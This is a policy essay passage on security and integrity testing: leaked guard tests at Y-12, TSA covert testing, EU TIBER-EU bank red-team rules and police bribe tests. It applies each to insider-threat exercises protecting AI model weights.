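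The evidence for this history is weaker than for the June test, because it consists of testimony that investigators found no document to support or refute. Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said the company trained its guards on the site's most vulnerable points, which the tests also targeted, so a guard who didn't know this might mistake ordinary training for a tip-off. This plausibly explains some of the stories, but not the batteries or the extra defenders. One of the two accepted that guards had tampered with the gear years earlier, and the company had acknowledged using standby guards and changed its procedures. The inspector general found the testimony compelling enough to call for action.

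Wackenhut's contract tied its fees to performance. Y-12 paid the company $2.2 million in award fees and rated its work "outstanding" for the period through July 2003, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. Wackenhut also helped plan the tests that its own guards took part in. The inspector general recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement and separate the planners from the defenders.

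An AI developer's security team could do all this with less effort. If it learns which department the tester works in, it can watch that department more closely for a month. If it learns only the dates, it can put its best analysts on those shifts, and no one has to lie about the result in either case.

### Three protesters and a leaked exam

Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at Y-12 and defaced the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Guards didn't see the intruders until they had cut through all three fences, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012).

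The alarms had worked, but the response to them failed. One officer checked the area with a movable camera, which procedures did not allow for that purpose, and missed the intruders although they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall took them for maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. Like the intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge, the guards had an ordinary explanation for what they noticed.

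Y-12 had good ratings before the break-in, and senior officials considered it one of the better-performing weapons sites. The ratings drew on quarterly reports, which drew on the contractors' self-assessments. An independent assessment in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. Routine checks of some equipment confirmed that it was sending a signal, but not that all its features worked. If one broken feature had been working, it would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. Each of these assessments could be accurate within its narrow scope even though the site as a whole failed.

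The department responded with a comprehensive inspection of Y-12, which started on 27 August and included a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 p.m. two nights later, the day before the guards were due to take the test, an inspector found a copy of it in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how it got there. The inspectors had sent the test, with answers, in an encrypted email to a few "trusted agents", people cleared to know about a test in order to check it. One of them worked for B&W, the company that operated the site. From him or his colleagues it travelled as follows:

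1. B&W forwarded the test to a manager at WSI Oak Ridge, the guard contractor, who was not a trusted agent.
2. The manager sent it to two officers for comment.
3. One of them mentioned it at the daily supervisors' meeting as a revised set of job knowledge questions, and emailed it to the shift captains.
4. At least two captains passed it on to their subordinates, and one sent it to two more lieutenants.
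5. One of those lieutenants made copies for the guards and forwarded it again, after which it reached the official with the patrol vehicle.

WSI Oak Ridge was the renamed Wackenhut, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). Its staff all denied intending to cheat. They said they had mistaken the document for a training aid and hadn't noticed the heading that marked it as a test, but the inspector general didn't believe this explanation. One officer had warned in an email that it would not be a good idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit". The company's response to B&W later included a version of the email without that phrase. The officer said he had drafted the change, decided against it and then printed the wrong copy. The inspector general couldn't establish whether that was true, and the company dismissed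 the officer for being less than truthful. The company also lost its contract at Y-12.

Inspectors rewrote the compromised test before anyone took it, which the inspector general attributed to luck. A B&W official also said he had handled inspection material the same way at another high-security site, so similar leaks may have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

### When only the people under test can check it

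The 2003 leak gave away the mock attacks, and the 2012 leak gave away the questions and answers of a written exam. In both cases, the organisation under test had a legitimate reason to handle the secret. In 2003, guards routinely took part in computer simulations of attacks. In 2012, the contractor's staff were the people who knew Y-12 well enough to say whether the questions made sense. The federal official who received the test thought commenting on it wasn't his job, and inspection officials said their colleagues at many sites lacked the expertise to do so.

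An AI developer would face the same difficulty. To place a marker file realistically, the control team needs somebody who understands how the company stores its weights, and that person probably works with the people who watch the logs. Someone could also leak the test without meaning to cheat. If the Y-12 officers had sincerely mistaken the test for a training aid, their guards would still have had the answers.

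The inspectors responded to the leak by using emails that recipients couldn't forward, and in at least one case they checked the material in person. The inspector general noted that the original email had asked for comments without telling anybody to keep the test secret. Red-team tests at European banks now include written secrecy rules for control teams. A control team could also prepare twenty scenarios and pick one at random on the morning of the exercise, so that a guard or analyst who had seen them all still wouldn't know which was coming. It could give each person a slightly different version, such as one with a different fictitious project name, and watch the company's chat and search logs for those names. A match would show who had leaked the plan.

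The 2012 leak was itself an insider incident, in which people with authorised access passed sensitive material to others who shouldn't have had it. Encryption and a short list of recipients should have prevented this, but neither helped once the first recipient forwarded the material. An inspector would have learned a good deal about Y-12 by planning the same episode as an exercise, but he discovered the leak by glancing into a car.

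### Findings that nobody fixed, at Y-12 and at airports

Even a secret test can achieve nothing if nobody repairs the faults it finds. At Y-12, federal and contractor officials received a daily report of all the broken security equipment, but none of them recognized the combined effect of the failures. While a device was out of service, the site relied on substitutes such as sending a guard to look. Federal officials believed they had no power to make the contractor repair a device as long as a substitute was in place. A senior official thought that the overuse of substitutes, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent.

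The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and baggage at US airports, sends testers to try to get prohibited items past its own staff. In 2015 it set up a formal process for dealing with systemic weaknesses that these tests revealed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in 2019. It found that TSA's testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015, and that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work on a problem. The auditors attributed the delays partly to a lack of deadlines.

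Nine submissions are too few to say much about how serious the weaknesses were, and an office may have improved something without closing the file. But managers can't tell from a process that closed no cases in about three years whether the tests make passengers safer. For an insider exercise, the rules of engagement could set an owner and a deadline for each finding before testing starts. After the deadline, the control team could have a different tester repeat the successful route to check that the fix was made and not just recorded in a ticketing system.

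The airport tests measured screeners and their equipment, so they provide little information about a baggage handler or mechanic who works past the checkpoint every day. A mock assault on a reactor likewise provides little information about an engineer who has spent ten years learning which valve matters. The nuclear tests come closest to covering such a person through the design-basis threat, which assumes that attackers have inside help, but the NRC doesn't publish how, or how often, its exercises simulate that help.

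Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from any of these programmes. The public version of the TSA review omits material that the government considers classified or sensitive. The NRC (2026) told Congress that it had nothing classified to report about the 2025 nuclear exercises, but it still withholds the enclosure with the detailed results from the public. Outsiders know that two exercises failed, but not at which plants, whether the attackers had an accomplice, or whether the same weakness had appeared three years earlier.

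An organization that needs to hide an open route can still publish how many weaknesses it found, how many it fixed and how long the oldest remaining one has been open. Publishing the count of nine unresolved vulnerabilities at TSA, for example, gave attackers no information about where to try.

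## Bank red-team tests under TIBER-EU and DORA

European Union law requires the bloc's most important banks to hire testers to attack their live computer systems without telling the staff who defend those systems. The requirement is in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 law on how financial firms withstand cyberattacks and computer failures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how to run the tests.

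The regulation closely follows an older method called TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed it together and published it in 2018. The current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), also serves as a handbook for the DORA tests. The ECB expects that banks would find it challenging to run the tests from the legal standards alone, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*.

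A bank's defenders, unlike guards at American nuclear plants, don't know when a mock attack is coming, so these tests can measure whether anyone notices an intruder on an ordinary day.

### Which firms must take part

The obligation covers every bank that regulators class as systemically important. It also covers payment firms that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years, the institutions that clear and settle securities trades, the leading trading venues and the largest insurers. Authorities may excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test. They may also add other kinds of firm, such as the crypto companies mentioned in the regulation.

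Significant banks must be tested at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The ECB's framework treats three years as the normal interval because the tests are expensive. It is designed for firms whose computer security is already mature, since a firm whose routine penetration tests still find easy ways in could learn about its weaknesses in two weeks instead of a year.

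### From notification to the final report

A test begins when the authority notifies the firm, and it takes more than a year. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) estimates how many hours the head of the control team will need in each phase:

| Phase | Length | Main work | Hours a week for the head of the control team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 24 weeks | Choosing what to test, hiring the testers | 4–8 |
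| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | Studying likely attackers, choosing scenarios | 8–16 |
| Attack | 14–15 weeks | Writing the plan, then at least 12 weeks of attacks | 10–30 |
| Closure | 18 weeks | Reports, replay, repair plan | 8–12 |

The phases add up to between 60 and 63 weeks, and the attacks may take up only a fifth of that.

During preparation, the firm lists its critical functions and says which ones the test will cover. It must explain any omissions, and its board must approve the list. For each computer system in the test, the control team sets at least one flag, an objective such as reading a protected database. A flag serves the same purpose as a marker file in an insider exercise. A test manager from the authority follows the whole process and must approve the main documents.

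Next, an outside intelligence firm studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for employees' usernames and passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, revealing posts by staff, data for sale on criminal markets and ways into the buildings. It then proposes scenarios based on real groups that might attack the bank.

The head of the control team picks at least three scenarios. These must include one that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. One of the three may be an attack that nobody has yet seen in practice.

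An AI developer that followed this rule would have to simulate both the theft of weights and corruption, such as an employee slipping malicious documents into the training data.

The testers then turn the scenarios into a detailed plan and carry it out, reporting to the control team and the test manager at least weekly. Twelve weeks is long for a security test, but it is short for a patient insider. A tester who copied one batch of files a month, as Linwei Ding did at first, would fit in about three. If the defenders had a 10% chance of noticing each batch, their chance of catching the tester would be

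1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

or 27%, compared with 72% over a year. The minimum is a floor, so a firm with reason to fear slow theft could agree a longer attack phase.

### The control team at work

The control team consists of its head, a few experts on the firm's systems and business, and a senior executive to whom the head can turn for decisions. The ECB wants it to be as small as possible. Even so, its time is expensive. Summing the ECB's estimates over all phases gives 412 to 954 hours for the head and 248 to 528 hours for each other member. A team of five would therefore need

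- at least 412 + 4 × 248 = 1,404 hours
- at most 954 + 4 × 528 = 3,066 hours

or very roughly one to two years of one person's work, before the firm pays a single tester.

Much of this time goes to keeping the test secret. Everyone refers to it by a code name, and the control team must consult the test manager before involving any of the defenders. The testers may also tell the control team, for example, not to visit certain websites, because a visit could alert the defenders. The ECB acknowledges that team members may find it hard to do their ordinary jobs without raising suspicion, and suggests that they sign confidentiality agreements as protection.

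The test manager can invalidate a test if someone compromises its secrecy or if there are strong signs of foul play. The firm then gets no official certificate for its year of work, so managers have a strong reason to keep the test secret.

The three-year cycle is harder to hide. Defenders who remember a test in 2025 can guess that another is due around 2028 and may watch more closely that year, though they still won't know which weeks the test will run.

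Defenders who detect the testers will treat them as real criminals. The test is meant to measure this response, so the control team steps in only when the response threatens the business or involves outsiders. The ECB's examples include defenders shutting down critical servers, alerting the supervisor or filing a police report. The head of the control team then pauses the test and resolves the problem while revealing as little as possible.

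The regulation lists the defenders' own actions among the risks a control team must assess. At an AI developer, analysts who believed someone was stealing model weights might cut off the servers in the middle of a training run. Someone on the control team would need early warning of that decision and the authority to stop it.

A real attack could happen during the test. To help the control team tell the two apart, the testers give it a list of the web domains, email addresses and file fingerprints they plan to use, as described in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025). This is harder in an insider exercise, because a tester who works through an ordinary employee's account may use no special domain or malicious file. The control team would then need a precise log of all the tester's actions to spot one that someone else took.

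### Leg-ups in practice

Real attackers may spend months preparing and may ignore the law. The regulation allows an outside red team of three people, who would put in only 36 person-weeks of work over 12 weeks. The ECB's framework partly makes up for this by giving testers leg-ups past obstacles, for the same reason Nevo gave, which is that a capable attacker would get past them eventually.

Under TIBER-EU, the testers write down in the test plan what each leg-up consists of, who will grant it and by when. Both the control team and the authority's test manager must approve each one. Nevo instead imagined testers having a few leg-ups that they could use when they chose.

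Suppose the plan gives the testers four weeks to get into the bank's network, four to move through it and four to reach the flags. If they are still outside after the first four weeks, the control team gives them a working laptop and an employee's account. The bank has then learned that its outer defences kept a small team out for four weeks, which it would not have learned if the testers had started with the account. The rest of the test is in effect a simulated insider exercise.

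Under the framework, the control team may not help the testers by giving them a flag or switching off a security control. A test can still follow RAND's rule that testers attack each layer separately, because the control team can place them behind the outer layer while leaving every layer running.

A leg-up can also reveal the test. The ECB tells control teams to prepare so that they can grant one without raising an alarm. An alert administrator would be suspicious of a new account with no manager, start date or history, so a company would do better to create the account weeks earlier through its normal hiring process.

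The testers must list the leg-ups in their report, and the firm must list them in its summary for the authority. If the testers reached the flag from a borrowed account, this disclosure keeps them from claiming that they broke in and managers from claiming that the network was impenetrable.

### What testers may do to staff

The regulation doesn't require an insider scenario. With the test manager's approval, a bank could run three scenarios involving foreign hackers and never test what a dishonest employee could do. But scenarios must be based on real threats, which would make an insider scenario hard to leave out at a company like Google, which has already lost secrets to an insider.

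Several permitted methods come close to simulating an insider. The framework's possible activities include sending people into the firm under various guises to gather intelligence, and deceiving staff by email, by telephone or in person. Testers may also try to enter a building and plant a device, provided they have the firm's formal consent and stay within the law. The ECB tells firms to get a thorough legal analysis first. The test plan must set ethical limits on deceiving staff and explain how the testers will protect the privacy of the people involved.

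The ECB wants contracts with testers to forbid blackmail, "threatening or bribing employees", and harm such as unauthorised destruction of equipment. The regulation's own list of forbidden acts covers damage to systems, disruption of critical functions, attacks outside the agreed scope and disclosure of the results, but not bribery.

A staged bribe of the kind RAND may have had in mind for SL4 therefore can't be part of a TIBER-EU test, at least if the employee doesn't know that the offer is fake. The testers can still find out what a bribed clerk could reach, because the control team can give them a clerk's account as a leg-up, but not how many clerks would take the money or whether those who refused would report the offer.

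That may be a sensible division of labour. When testers reach a flag from a clerk's account, they expose a fault in the bank's permissions, which engineers can fix without accusing anybody. But if a clerk accepted a fake bribe, the bank would have a disciplinary case, and perhaps a legal one, during a test that is supposed to stay secret.

### Testers who already work there

TIBER-EU strongly encourages firms to use outside testers and allows internal ones only in exceptional circumstances. A team that mixes the two counts as internal. Significant banks can't use internal testers at all. Other firms need the test manager's approval and must hire outside testers for every third test. At one test every three years, a firm could go nine years between tests by outsiders.

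One of the ECB's reasons is that internal testers know what the firm can detect, which gives them an advantage over an outside attacker. A simulated insider exercise needs testers with that advantage, because a real insider would have it too. Outside testers with a borrowed account don't know, for example, that a certain alarm goes unread on Fridays or that a particular colleague approves every request.

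The ECB's other concerns still apply. Internal testers may have grown used to the firm's systems, and they may be less open about what they find. The ECB recommends a compromise that suits an insider exercise well, in which an experienced outsider manages the test alongside the firm's own testers. The regulation also requires internal testers to have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for at least a year, which would rule out testing from a week-old account that poorly imitates an employee's.

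The framework bars internal testers from the team that responds to incidents. An AI developer should probably also keep them away from anyone who writes the alarm rules, or the testers will know which thresholds to stay under.

### Joint replay and the repair plan

When the attacks end, the head of the control team tells the defenders that a test took place. The testers have four weeks to write a report. The defenders then write their own, which must state for every step of the attack what they detected and which log entries prove it. Within ten weeks of the end of the attacks, both sides go through the test together step by step, which the ECB calls a replay.

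Comparing the two reports shows how long the defenders took to detect the steps they caught and why they missed others. They need better logging if an attack left no trace, and a better alarm or more analysts if it left a trace that nobody read. Google's logs contained Ding's uploads throughout, so an exercise replaying his theft would have shown the company that it needed to improve its alarms.

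The testers also explain what they could have done with more time. Both sides then jointly try out attacks that didn't fit into the original test, sometimes on live systems. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) also allows them to cooperate before the attacks end, but only as a last resort to keep a test from ending early.

Replay would be more awkward after an insider exercise. Outside testers go back to their own company, but an engineer who had spent a year deceiving colleagues would have to explain to them in detail how the deception worked and then keep working with them. The control team could let an outside manager present the findings, although the colleagues would probably work out who had used the account.

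After the replay, the firm writes a repair plan. For each weakness, it must give the cause, the remedy, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. Unlike the TSA with its airport weaknesses, a bank has to give its supervisor a date and an owner for each repair. The regulation doesn't require the testers to check the repairs, so they might go untested until the next full test, which might be three years away.

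Finally, the authority issues an attestation, a certificate that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. It records the dates, the functions covered and left out, and whether the firm used internal testers, but not whether the testers reached any flags. The ECB insists that firms neither pass nor fail the test.

### Cost, scarce testers and the supervisor

Each test is expensive, but the framework reduces the cost per firm by spacing tests out and letting firms that share computer systems take one together. A bank that operates in several countries can also use one test in all of them, because authorities recognise each other's attestations.

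Good testers are scarce. The regulation requires the manager of an outside red team to have at least five years' experience and two other testers to have at least two years each. The team must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and the testers must supply five references. A firm that can't find testers who meet these criteria may hire others if it records how it reduces the extra risk. This exception keeps the programme running, but standards will drop when many banks test at once and demand is highest.

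Supervisors' knowledge of the flaws is a more difficult problem, because a bank that expects to be punished for weaknesses has a reason to choose easy scenarios. For the significant banks, the ECB is both the supervisor and the testing authority, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow notes, so it can separate the two roles only by assigning them to different staff. The regulation strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same firm during the test, unless the authorities lack the people or expertise.

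Authorities may also ask for reports without sensitive details such as machine names. Countries that adopt TIBER-EU can formally exclude the supervisor from the test itself. But in a DORA test, the summary and the repair plan still go to the supervisor, and the framework includes only a non-binding request that any follow-up respect the test's purpose as a learning experience.

The tests are not graded, which is supposed to make honesty easier. The NRC's staff used a similar argument for dropping the labels on nuclear exercises. But the NRC is also stepping back from running the exercises, while a bank's test manager takes part in every phase and can object to a scenario that is too easy before the attack begins.

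The public learns very little from these tests. Under the framework, authorities should look for weaknesses that recur across tests and pass them on to "relevant stakeholders" in an appropriate form. They may also share anonymised lessons with a knowledge centre at the ECB. This helps other banks, but depositors can't find out how often testers reach their flags, whereas citizens could once find out how many nuclear exercises had failed. More openness is possible, since the Bank of England publishes anonymised summaries of the weaknesses found under CBEST, its similar scheme.

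### What an AI developer could copy

The ECB's framework isn't limited to finance. Any type of firm can use it, and a country that adopts it may extend it to sectors such as telecommunications. An AI developer could therefore start with the published documents, without waiting for a law. It would lack the authority that stands behind a bank test:

| Part of the bank tests | What a developer could do alone | What a public body would add |
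|---|---|---|
| Control team, code names, leg-ups, replay | All of it | A test manager who can declare the test invalid |
| Outside testers | Demand references, experience and insurance | A minimum standard that every developer must meet |
| Threat intelligence | Hire an intelligence firm | Knowledge from national intelligence agencies |
| Regular tests | Promise a schedule | A duty to test even in a busy year |
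| Repair plan | Name owners and deadlines | Someone outside the company who sees missed deadlines |
| Attestation | Publish its own statement | A certificate that other authorities accept |
| Lessons from other firms | Share with willing competitors | Anonymised findings from all of them |

The public body matters most when the test conflicts with the developer's interests. A company that wants to find its own flaws can set up a competent control team itself. But its executives may be less willing to go through with a test that threatens to delay a launch, and without the public body, nobody outside the company would know if they cancelled it.

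Even an attestation without results would give the public more information than AI developers do now. A certificate listing the dates, the systems covered and the type of testers would not help a thief, but it would show, for example, whether the insider simulations that Anthropic planned in 2024 took place.

The delegated regulation also shows that a legislature can define a serious test. It sets a minimum length, a minimum number of scenarios, qualifications for testers and the contents of each report. California's and New York's AI laws lack these details. Regulators would have to change some of the requirements for insider exercises, which need a compulsory insider scenario and a longer attack phase. The three-year interval between tests is also too long for a company that may replace its most valuable model several times in that period.

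Testing live systems would also need more care at an AI developer. Bank testers already have to keep the bank's functions running. An AI developer could let testers into its real storage system with a marker file, but it would probably want a replica for any scenario that corrupts training.

Jurisdiction would also make it harder to apply the European approach directly. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so a European authority would probably need the US government's help to supervise a test on their systems. The authority would also have to recruit test managers who understand how these companies train and store models. Irregular and the other firms that sell such tests to AI developers would be looking for the same people.

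## Bribe and temptation tests of police officers and public officials

The European bank tests can't show how many clerks would take a bribe. Some police forces have tried to measure dishonesty directly by giving their own officers a chance to steal. New York's police department has done this since the 1990s, and an outside commission has reviewed its programme.

### New York's staged crimes

Campisi (2000), in *Corruption in the Criminal Justice System*, describes a 1992 scandal in which New York police officers used what they had learned on the job to steal money and drugs from dealers. A commission led by Milton Mollen found worse corruption than an inquiry had found 20 years earlier, according to a paper from the South African research centre CSVR (2003). On the Mollen Commission's recommendation, the department formed its Internal Affairs Bureau in 1993. Campisi, who ran the bureau,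 wrote that it received about 22,000 calls a year.

Drug dealers have good reason not to complain when a police officer steals their cash and drugs, and a disciplinary panel may not believe them if they do. In a staged theft, the victim is an investigator who can testify, and a camera may record the officer.

In one integrity test that later led to a court case, an undercover officer pretended to be drunk in a car parked illegally near a fire hydrant. The department had video of another officer taking $20 from the car. That officer pleaded guilty to taking the money, then went through a departmental trial on a second charge of making false statements about the incident in an official interview.

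The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) describes two kinds of test run by the bureau. Targeted tests tempted a particular officer who had been accused of corruption, while random tests tempted whichever officer turned up. Even random tests often took place where the bureau had some general intelligence about corruption, so the officers tested were not a representative sample of the force. This was a problem for the statistics the department also hoped to get from the random programme.

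### What the commission found

Mayor Rudolph Giuliani created the Commission to Combat Police Corruption in February 1995, after blocking a City Council plan for an independent agency with the power to demand documents. The commission had a handful of lawyers and lacked that power, so it depended on the police department's cooperation. It still looked closely at the integrity tests, and in 1996 it hired the accountants KPMG Peat Marwick to review the random testing programme. Its *Sixth Annual Report* (2001) refers to several reports on integrity testing.

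For the review summarised in the fifth report, the commission examined a sample of tests from 1998 and 1999, including audio and video tapes. It thought the programme sophisticated but found that the random scenarios had become too routine and that officers might recognise them. Targeted tests were more creative, but some didn't fit the allegation. An officer accused of robbing dealers, for example, might still hand in a lost wallet. Equipment failures often spoiled the recordings, and sometimes the investigators didn't try to record at all. Without a recording, the only evidence may be the conflicting accounts of two officers.

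The department replied that its tests were realistic, and that even tests officers could easily identify were a meaningful deterrent.

The commission's summary doesn't include the number of officers tested or the number who failed. Those figures would have been useful, but they would also have been hard to interpret. Suppose that a share d of officers would steal if they thought nobody was watching, and that officers recognise a share r of the tests and behave well in those. The failure rate is then

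f = d × (1 − r)

A 2% failure rate would result if 2% of officers would steal and none recognised the tests, or if 10% would steal and officers recognised four tests in five. The true share who would steal may be higher than this calculation suggests, because dishonest officers have more reason than honest ones to look out for tests.

A force could distinguish between the two explanations by introducing a new scenario with about the same level of temptation. If officers fail it much more often than the old one, the old scenario was probably too familiar. The force could also ask officers who passed whether they had guessed that it was a test, though this would give away the scenario.

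### Whether the tests deter anyone

RAND cites no study for its statement that some forms of integrity testing "have been shown to deter employee misconduct".

A convincing study would introduce tests in randomly chosen police precincts and leave the others alone for a year or two. It would compare the two groups on an outcome that the tests don't produce themselves, such as how much cash officers hand in from real lost wallets. Complaints would be a poor measure, since a public campaign against corruption may encourage more people to complain.

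New York's experience can't substitute for such a study, because the department made other changes along with the tests. It formed a new internal affairs bureau, involved precinct commanders in internal investigations, and revised recruitment, supervision and discipline. Crime in the city was also falling. Campisi acknowledged in 2000 that corruption scandals still occurred. If officers did steal less after 1993, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the tests.

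Moldova began testing officials in 2014. Cristina Tarna, deputy head of the country's National Anticorruption Centre, said that officials had started to disclose bribery attempts for the first time, according to IPN's *CC deprived Anticorruption Center of important instrument for preventing corruption*. Judges had also come forward, and she counted seven cases. The effect is plausible, because officials who suspect that an offer is a test have a strong reason to report it. But seven reports with no comparison group are weak evidence, especially from an agency defending its own powers. In the same article a lawyer, Vitalie Catana, said that testing doesn't help fight corruption, but he cited only his professional experience. RAND's "have been shown" is therefore stronger than the New York or Moldovan evidence justifies.

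There is a better theoretical case for deterrence. A committee of the Parliament of Australia described the aim of integrity tests as creating an "omnipresence", a sense that somebody will probably notice wrongdoing. Suppose that a company stages 50 bribe offers a year and that real recruiters make one. If employees know about the programme and can't tell the offers apart, the chance that any given offer is a test is

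50 ÷ 51 ≈ 98%

Even a thoroughly dishonest employee should refuse at those odds. With only five staged offers a year, the chance that an offer was staged would still be 83%. Real offers are rare at most organisations, so a small programme could in principle make nearly every offer look like a trap.

The calculation fails if employees can tell test offers from real ones, so the department's reply to the commission is only partly right. Australian criminologists have compared integrity tests to random breath tests for drivers. A drunk driver who recognises a checkpoint can't pass by behaving well for a minute, because the alcohol is already in the blood, but a police officer who recognises a planted wallet can pass by handing it in. Officers who spot an obvious integrity test are reminded that somebody is watching, but they also learn what a test looks like and may conclude that anything different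 is real.

Publicity creates the same problem. Baltimore's new police commissioner, Darryl De Sousa, announced random integrity tests in 2018. According to Police Magazine's *Baltimore Officers to Face Integrity Tests, New Commissioner Says* (2018), examples included cash planted on a park bench and test calls to a district station. An officer who read this would have known that cash found on a bench might be a test.

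An AI developer has a harder task than a police force. Few companies would stage the months-long recruitment that Nevo described, so employees could reasonably assume that a sudden offer of cash is a test and that a slow, generous friendship is genuine. The programme would then deter crude recruiters but not patient ones.

### What 50 random tests would catch

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom ten would sell their access, and it tests 50 people a year at random. Each of the ten has a 5% chance of being among the 50, so the chance that the company tests at least one of them is

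1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or 40%. If half of the dishonest employees take the bait when tested, each has a 2.5% chance of getting caught that year. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 0.22

or 22%. On average the company would catch one of the ten every four years. For a 90% chance of catching at least one within a year, it would have to test about 410 people, at which point the programme would hardly be a secret.

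A year without a failed test is also weak evidence that no employee would take a bribe. This company would see no failures in fifty tests 78% of the time, even though ten of its employees would accept a bribe.

The company would do better to test only the people who can reach the weights. Under RAND's SL3 limit of 50 people, 50 tests would cover the whole group. If one of the 50 would sell the weights, and would accept a test bribe half the time, the company has a 50% chance of catching that person in the first year. But colleagues talk to one another, so after the first round most of them would probably know what the test looked like, and the second round would measure whether they recognized it more than whether they were honest.

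Some random checks don't involve temptation. In the framework for protecting technical secrets by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the third level includes random checks of employees' workspaces, devices and handling of sensitive material. The fourth adds compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that somebody else temporarily does the work and may notice misuse. It also adds "canary traps", slightly altered versions of a secret that reveal who leaked it. The framework doesn't include a staged bribe, but it builds on the security levels for model weights, so a developer at SL4 for weights would still need some form of integrity test.

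### Targeted tests and the cost of suspicion

Targeted tests are much more efficient if the suspicion is well founded. Suppose that tips and unusual log entries produce a list of 20 names, five of which belong to the ten dishonest employees. If the company tests all 20, and half of the dishonest take the bait, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

or 97%, with fewer than half as many tests. If the list is no better than a random draw, the chance falls to about 10%. The benefit comes entirely from the quality of the list, and a planted employee whom nobody suspects won't be on it.

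The drawback is that the company secretly investigates 15 innocent people. Some will be on the list because a colleague dislikes them, or because they often travel to see family in a country that worries the security team. Such a list can easily become a list of foreign-born staff. If the company keeps a record after an employee passes, the suspicion may also affect a later decision about promoting that person.

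A targeted investigation can also clear people of allegations, as in one case in the commission's report. A caller accused a school safety agent of having an unlicensed pistol, admitting to marijuana use on a job application, keeping students' property and using unnecessary force on a student. The bureau interviewed the caller within a day and recorded a phone call between the caller and the agent, which led to a search warrant and the discovery of the pistol. Investigators also concluded that the agent had not kept the property or made the statements about drugs. The caller knew the agent and could talk with them naturally, which a tester posing as a stranger with a bribe could not have done.

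Australian police forces have mostly preferred targeted tests. *Police Integrity Testing in Australia* (Prenzler and Ronken, 2001) reported that some agencies had seriously considered random tests, but that legal, ethical and practical concerns had kept all of them from starting any except drug and alcohol tests. Two more agencies were planning targeted tests. Prenzler and Ronken thought drug and alcohol tests seemed useful. They also discussed the possible benefits of random integrity tests as a kind of audit of behaviour, but only in theory, since Australia had no such programme to evaluate.

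Police managers have similar preferences. *Senior police managers' views on integrity testing, and drug and alcohol testing* (2006) surveyed 114 of them, mostly in Australia. Support was very high for targeted tests where managers suspected serious corruption, and moderate for random tests in serious cases. Managers were divided on using either kind for minor misconduct. The survey did not measure whether the tests work, and constables who might face them could well have answered differently.

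### When a test becomes entrapment

In the United States, a criminal defendant can plead entrapment if government agents induced the crime and the defendant wasn't already disposed to commit it. Merely providing an opportunity doesn't count as inducement. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents using invented names had written to a man for more than two years before he ordered illegal pornography by post. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he was disposed to break the law before the letters began.

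The New York hydrant test looks safe by this standard. Police officers often deal with drunk drivers, cash is often within reach, and nobody urged the officer to take it. *Integrity testing*, an Australian paper, says a court would most likely find entrapment if the inducements were foreign to the work environment.

That line is a problem for AI developers because engineers are not normally offered a million dollars for model weights, and a test that realistically imitated a patient recruiter would resemble the two years of letters in *Jacobson*. The more closely government testers imitated a foreign intelligence service, the harder it would be to convict anyone who gave in.

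The European Court of Human Rights has a similar rule. Police may investigate in an essentially passive way, but a trial is unfair if the conviction rests on an offence that the police incited. In *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), an officer from an anti-corruption unit offered a prosecutor money to get someone acquitted. The prosecutor at first refused, then accepted after the officer repeated the offer. The court found his trial unfair. This suggests that a tester staging a bribe should make one offer and accept a refusal.

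Both rules restrain the state. A private company that stages a bribe without any involvement from the authorities faces a different set of limits:

| Limit | Public body | Private company acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entrapment defence in US criminal trials | Applies to its agents | Doesn't apply |
| European rule against police incitement | Applies | Doesn't apply directly |
| US rule against prosecuting people with answers they gave under threat of dismissal | Applies | Generally doesn't apply |
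| Independence of judges | Limits how it may test them | Not relevant |
| Employment contracts, privacy and discrimination law | Applies | Applies |

An integrity test usually leads to an interview. New York police officers must answer the department's questions about their duties or risk dismissal, but under the Supreme Court's 1967 decision in *Garrity v. New Jersey*, prosecutors can't use the compelled answers in a criminal case. A private employer can usually demand answers under threat of dismissal without triggering that protection.

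A company can lose this freedom by working too closely with the authorities, because courts may treat a private person acting at the government's direction as a government agent. If US intelligence agencies ran exercises at AI companies, as Banerjee and Aarne propose, their testers would be government agents from the start. A company that plans to refer employees who fail the test to the police should therefore get legal advice before making the offer.

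### Moldova's law on testing officials

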